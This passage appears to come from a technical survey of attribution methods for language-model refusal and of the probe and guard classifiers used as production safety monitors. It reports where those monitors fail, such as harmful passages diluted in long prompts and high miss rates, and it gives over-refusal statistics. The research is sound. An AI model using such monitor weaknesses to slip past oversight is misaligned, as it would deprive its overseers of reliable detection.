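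The second column also shows that AUROC can be misleading for a monitor. Gemma's probe had an AUROC of 0.980 on AdvBench without the request but caught only 21% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. Even that rate is high when harmful messages are rare. If 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, a monitor that catches half of them at a 1% false alarm rate will raise about 200 false alarms for every correct one.

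David and Fomin don't claim that their probes recognize harmfulness itself. Running these probes on the prompts with bombs replaced by bread would be a direct reply to Wang and colleagues.

### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have built probes for real traffic, where false alarms have to be much rarer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They deliberately tested the probes on data that differed from the training data in length, format and source. Google drew on this work for the monitors it now uses in Gemini.

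| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
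| Selected probe, highest-scoring window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The failures on long prompts come largely from how a probe combines its token scores. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes the scores from a short harmful passage. Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but gives a long harmless text many more chances to produce a high score. The selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window average. It was not trained on long prompts, which would have required 22 times the resources.

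The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is a serious problem. The selected probe's weighted error of 2.64% therefore doesn't mean that it catches 97% of attacks. In the other tests with harmful prompts, the probe missed between 2% and 42% of those prompts. No classifier was best on every kind of data.

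Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model classifies the uncertain ones. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which also starts with a linear probe. The probe screens every exchange between a user and the model for help with weapons of mass destruction. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. During training, the probe's logits are averaged over a sliding window so that one odd token can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both companies now use systems that start with a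 probe.

In a trial on real traffic, Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Since almost all traffic is harmless, 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false alarm rate. We can't tell from this rate how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were. The system needed less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier.

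Reporting only the highest window score also affects attribution. Suppose a message contains two harmful passages with window scores of 4.0 and 3.9. The gradient gives all the credit to the first passage and none to the second. Removing the first passage lowers the score by only 0.1, which makes that passage look unimportant too. This is saturation before the last step, as with the reward that counted only one citation. Showing all the window scores would reveal both passages.

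## Tests on refusal: annotated trigger words and interventions

An analyst has to represent a refusal as a number before attributing it. The first section described two measures, a classifier's verdict and the probability of typical opening phrases. Researchers use at least three others, and the measures can give conflicting results for the same request.

### Five ways to put a number on refusal

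A separate classifier that judges the finished reply can catch refusals in any wording, but it is hard to use for attribution. Gradients can't pass back through the model's choice of each word, so the analyst has to generate and classify a new reply for every word deleted from the request. Most attribution studies therefore use a number that the model computes while producing its reply.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measure refusal by the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B's reply begins with "I can't". They collected the model's replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled each reply as a refusal or not. About 88% of the refusals began with this phrase. On a balanced sample, its log-probability distinguished refusals from other replies with an AUROC of only 0.764.

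The logarithm also distorts the sizes of attributions. If the probability of "I can't" rises from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-10}$, its logarithm rises by 11.5, although the model almost certainly won't use the phrase either way. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the logarithm by only 2.2. A word with a large attribution may therefore have no visible effect on the reply.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts and showed that this refusal direction affects whether the model refuses. The projection of an activation vector onto the direction can serve as another measure of refusal. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) tested how well this measure separates harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model refused. The AUROC was 0.546 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.453 on Qwen3-8B, both close to chance.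 We can't compare these figures directly with 0.764, because the models, prompts and task all differ.

A direction can also be better at causing refusals than at detecting them. Habibi and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction at layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B made the model refuse 94% of harmless test prompts, although there were only 16 of them. Layer 7 separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better, but interventions there had less effect.

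Other studies compare two sets of opening words. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) lists eight tokens for refusal, including "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight for compliance, including "Sure" and "Here". It combines the logits in each set with a log-sum-exp. For a refusal set $R$ and a compliance set $C$, the difference is

$$\log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t} = \log \frac{P(R)}{P(C)}$$

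This margin cancels any function added equally to every logit, which would not change the softmax output. But the refusal set includes "I", which begins both "I can't" and "I'd be happy to help". To check that a component favors refusal in particular, the paper repeats its measurements with 16 control vocabularies of the same size.

The margin also depends on how the logits are combined. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) defines its margin in the text using the highest logit in each set, but its algorithm uses the average. Suppose two refusal tokens have logits of 10 and 2, and two compliance tokens have logits of 8 and 7. The highest logits favor refusal, 10 to 8, but the averages favor compliance, 7.5 to 6.

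| Way of combining logits | Refusal | Compliance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Log-sum-exp | 10.0 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

The model is about five times as likely to open with a refusal token as with a compliance token. The average still suggests that it leans towards complying, because a refusal token that the model would almost never choose counts as much as the others.

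*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares the log-likelihood of an entire refusal with that of an entire helpful response, instead of relying on opening words. Length can dominate this comparison unless each log-likelihood is divided by the number of tokens. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a 20-token refusal totals −10 and a 300-token answer totals −150. The paper uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods to compare versions of a model on the same pairs of responses, where length is less of a problem.

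### When nearly every reply begins with "Okay"

Opening words are an especially unreliable sign of refusal in models that reason before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to harmful requests from two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused.

They used contrastive integrated gradients to explain this opening. For the reasoning model, the target was the logit of "Okay" minus that of "Sorry". For an ordinary chat model from the same family, it was the reverse. On a request for a tutorial about making a weapon, the reasoning model's attributions fell mostly on words that gave the task its structure and instructions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model focuses on the task at the expense of safety. The attributions could be correct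 for the word "Okay", but they can't explain why the model complied, since its refusals also begin with "Okay". The illustration also uses only one request.

The first word can still affect whether a harmful request succeeds. Forcing replies to begin with "Safety" reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 37% to 4% on one reasoning model and from 49% to 20% on the other. Without intervention, however, the first word varies too little to distinguish refusals from compliance.

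An alternative is to measure the refusal after the reasoning. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, take a refusal that the model has already produced, keep its reasoning text $c$ fixed, and replace one word of the request at a time with a neutral mask. A word's score is the change in the average log-probability of the final reply's tokens:

$$s_i = \left| \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \Big[ \log p(y_t \mid x_{\text{mask } i}, c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \Big] \right|$$

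Here $A$ is the set of token positions in the final reply and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. They average the score over three ways of formatting the prompt.

Because the reasoning stays fixed, the score leaves out any effect a word has through the reasoning. If the reasoning already concludes that a request is dangerous, the model may refuse with or without the word that led to that conclusion. The word then gets a low score, just as one of two redundant signs of deception does when we remove only that sign. The score is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a word made the refusal more or less likely.

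### Agreement with annotated trigger words

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built a benchmark of 340 safe prompts, mostly of this kind, and 240 unsafe ones, each annotated with the words that might trigger a refusal. They checked whether three attribution methods picked out the same words on Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76 and word removal 0.71.

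The paper describes accuracy as a token-level match with the annotated words, but doesn't give the details needed to interpret these figures. "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?" has nine words, of which only "destroy" sounds dangerous. If accuracy is the share of all words labeled correctly, a method that highlights nothing scores 89% on this prompt, and 0.82 would be poor. If it is the share of prompts in which the top-ranked word is a trigger, choosing a word at random would be right 11% of the time on prompts like this one, and 0.82 would be impressive.

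The paper doesn't state the baseline for integrated gradients either, so we can't tell whether a different one would have matched SHAP's accuracy. It also doesn't give the number of prompts behind the accuracies. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the safe prompts, which leaves only about 29 false refusals. If the comparison used only these refusals and measured accuracy per prompt, the 6-point gap between SHAP and integrated gradients would be about two prompts. If it used all the safe prompts, most of the annotated "triggers" had not triggered a refusal.

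Even perfect agreement with annotators wouldn't prove that an attribution is faithful to the model. Annotators mark words that sound dangerous to them, and a fixed list of alarming words could match their choices without using any information about the model. Models also differ in how much such words affect them. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025, *Read the Scene, Not the Script*) wrote requests with a background sentence that could sound alarming and a question that determined whether an answer would do harm. When the background was alarming but the question was harmless, Llama-3-8B refused 65% of the requests, while a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 9%. Faithful attributions should therefore differ between the two models, even though the annotations would be identical.

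Disagreement with annotators doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong either. If each of two trigger words is enough on its own to cause a refusal, word removal correctly gives both a score near zero, but this test counts that as a mistake. This could be one reason word removal came last. A more direct check would be to replace the highlighted word with a harmless synonym and see whether the model still refuses.

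### Using the attributions to reduce false refusals

To reduce false refusals in four Llama models, Yuan and colleagues next tried three methods that used the words SHAP had identified. Rephrasing the prompt worked best on safe requests. The table shows the share of prompts each model complied with.

| Model | Safe prompts, before | Safe prompts, after | Unsafe prompts, before | Unsafe prompts, after |
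|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 94.0% | 97.9% | 39.0% | 43.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.8% | 97.5% | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.4% | 96.8% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 68.5% | 70.0% |

False refusals fell by roughly two thirds or more on every model, but compliance with unsafe prompts rose by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points. The other two methods also raised unsafe compliance, one of them by more than 15 points on Llama-2-13B. These increases are unsurprising if the words that cause false refusals also contribute to justified ones.

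The experiment doesn't show that the attributions caused the improvement. Rephrasing a prompt might help regardless of which words SHAP identified, and the experiment included no comparison with randomly chosen words.

Liu and colleagues did include that comparison. They took the highest-scoring words from harmful requests, had a language model write harmless requests containing the same words, and added these harmless requests to the safety training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They repeated this with words chosen in other ways.

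| Source of the words | Harmless requests refused | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No added requests | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| Random choice | 35.3% | 80.2% |
| Gradients | 34.3% | 80.1% |
| Attention weights | 32.7% | 85.3% |
| Word-masking scores | 28.0% | 85.9% |

Using random words achieved almost two thirds of the reduction in false refusals, so much of the benefit came from training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The masking scores reduced false refusals by another 7 points and blocked more attacks than random words did, which is better evidence that the scores contain useful information. Their advantage over attention weights is less certain, because it comes almost entirely from one of the three test sets, where false refusals fell from 19% to 8%. On the other two sets, the difference was 1 or 2 points.

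An attribution map that covers only the user's message can also miss causes of refusal outside it. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary safety training makes refusals depend partly on the formatting tokens that surround the message.

### Rankings of neurons, tested by intervention

Attribution can also rank a model's internal components. Eswar and colleagues ranked neuron rows, the sets of weights that each compute one output of a layer. They first ran a test unrelated to refusal, turning off the 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B that each method ranked least important. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, was then 98 with integrated gradients, 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and about 140,000 with ranking by average activation.

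The rankings by average activation were nevertheless very reproducible, so a stable ranking can be badly wrong about which components matter. Rankings from 8 and 128 texts had a rank correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP.

For refusal, the target was the margin between refusing and complying, compared across matched harmful and harmless prompts. A small set of rows, selected using the attributions, was turned off to test whether the model would refuse more harmful requests. Before the change, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests ranged from 2% for legal requests to 49% for hateful ones. After the rows selected with LRP, integrated gradients or a combination of the two were turned off, it refused 82% to 95% of requests involving hate or crime, and at most 8% of the matched harmless requests.

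Any damage to the same layers might make the model refuse more, so as a control, the researchers turned off the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer.

| Type of request | Refused, rows chosen by LRP | Refused, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The difference is large in every category. LRP had the advantage of settings chosen for it, but this can hardly explain a gap of 76.8% against 0.3%. This is strong evidence that LRP identified rows that affect refusal, not just the right layers.

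The rankings agreed much less. The top 1% of rows from LRP and from integrated gradients overlapped by 3% to 6%, measured as shared rows divided by all rows in either list. For two lists of 100 rows, that is about 6 to 11 rows in common. Intervening on the rows in either list still increased refusals, so neither list can include every row that controls refusal. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that the rows they found are sufficient to produce refusals, not that they are necessary. The experiment tests whole sets of rows, so it doesn't show whether the rows within a set are ranked correctly.

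Integrated gradients did better than the other method in 9 of 10 comparisons on two small Llama models, but the two methods were even on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A good result on one chat model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

The changes also raised the refusal rate on a harder set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 30% to between 57% and 88%, so the selected rows may relate more to sensitive topics than to real harm. For medical and legal requests, the researchers sometimes had to turn off about 10% of all rows, after which the model could no longer solve simple math problems.

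Eswar and colleagues also note that the attribution target depends on how a reply begins, and that the classifier that judged refusals responds to typical refusal phrases. A model that had learned only to start its replies like refusals could therefore pass both. They consider this unlikely because the effect carried over to a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm. But that benchmark varies the requests, whereas the concern is about the wording of the replies. A classifier that also detects harmful content after the opening would be a better check.

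Rankings of readable features can mislead in a different way. Habibi and colleagues used a linear model to predict the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 sparse autoencoder features. In five of six experiments, the largest positive weight belonged to a feature for ordinary requests for information, even though this feature is less active on prompts with a high refusal score (a correlation of −0.21 in one dataset). The researchers think the weight compensates for large negative weights on other features. The feature would then be a suppressor, like the formality activation in the earlier example of a deception probe. The linear model was also only modestly accurate on harmful prompts, predicting refusal correctly 67% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome.

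### Guard classifiers with two labels

Choosing a target is mostly not a problem for stand-alone guard classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models trained to judge whether content is safe. Their verdict comes at a fixed position and has two possible values, so the difference between the logits of those values is a natural target. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change this difference, and the verdict has no other wording that the target would miss.

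Besides refusing or complying, a chat model can ask a question, answer only part of a request or misunderstand it. Yuan and colleagues had to add a category for partial refusals, which made up 8.3% of DeepSeek-Coder's replies to safe prompts, compared with 12.8% for full refusals. Deleting a word can therefore make a chat model less likely to refuse without making it more likely to help. In a guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", lowering the probability of "unsafe" always raises the probability of "safe" by the same amount.

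In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) tested attributions on both guards. They studied conversations in which harmful intent emerges over several messages, and trained a separate model to highlight the user's words that led to an unsafe reply. To create training labels by intervention, they replaced a passage with neutral text, replayed the conversation, and counted the passage as evidence if the replies became clearly safer.

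Two human annotators marked the essential messages in the test conversations before seeing the highlights. The first column of the table shows how often the highlights included messages each annotator had marked, in the 117 conversations that both considered at least partly unsafe. The other columns come from a different dataset and show how often a guard's verdict changed from unsafe to safe after the researchers deleted 15% of the user's words.

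| Words selected by | Matches both annotators | Llama Guard changes verdict | ShieldGemma changes verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attribution model | 99.1% | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Removing one message at a time | 70.9% | – | – |
| Random choice | 34.8% | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| List of alarming words | 18.8% | 7.2% | 7.0% |

Alarming words did worse than random ones on every measure. They seem to matter less here than in false refusals of single prompts, perhaps because each message in these conversations can look innocent. The random control matters because deleting any words from a conversation can make it look safer.

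These attributions don't come from the guards. The highlights show where a conversation became harmful, and the deletions show that the guards often depend on those words, but neither shows how a guard reached its verdict. The two guards agreed on only 255 of the 1,700 conversations that at least one of them flagged, so a single set of highlights is unlikely to explain both fully. Computing integrated gradients from each guard's own logit difference would show how much the guards differ in the words they rely on.

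The researchers compared their model with standard gradient methods on a smaller set of conversations. Its average precision at ranking messages was 91.5%, compared with 83.1% for gradient times input and 76.0% for integrated gradients. But their model was trained on labels for evidence, which the gradient methods don't use.

Accurate detection didn't guarantee good highlights. A version of the model that read each message without the context of the others detected unsafe conversations with an average precision of 97.5%, compared with 94.5% for the full model. But deleting the words it highlighted changed its verdict in only 17% of unsafe conversations, compared with 48% for the full model.

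All of these deletion tests start from an unsafe verdict. The trained model still highlighted supposed evidence of harm in 42% of 587 harmless conversations about sensitive topics, slightly more than the list of alarming words did (37%).
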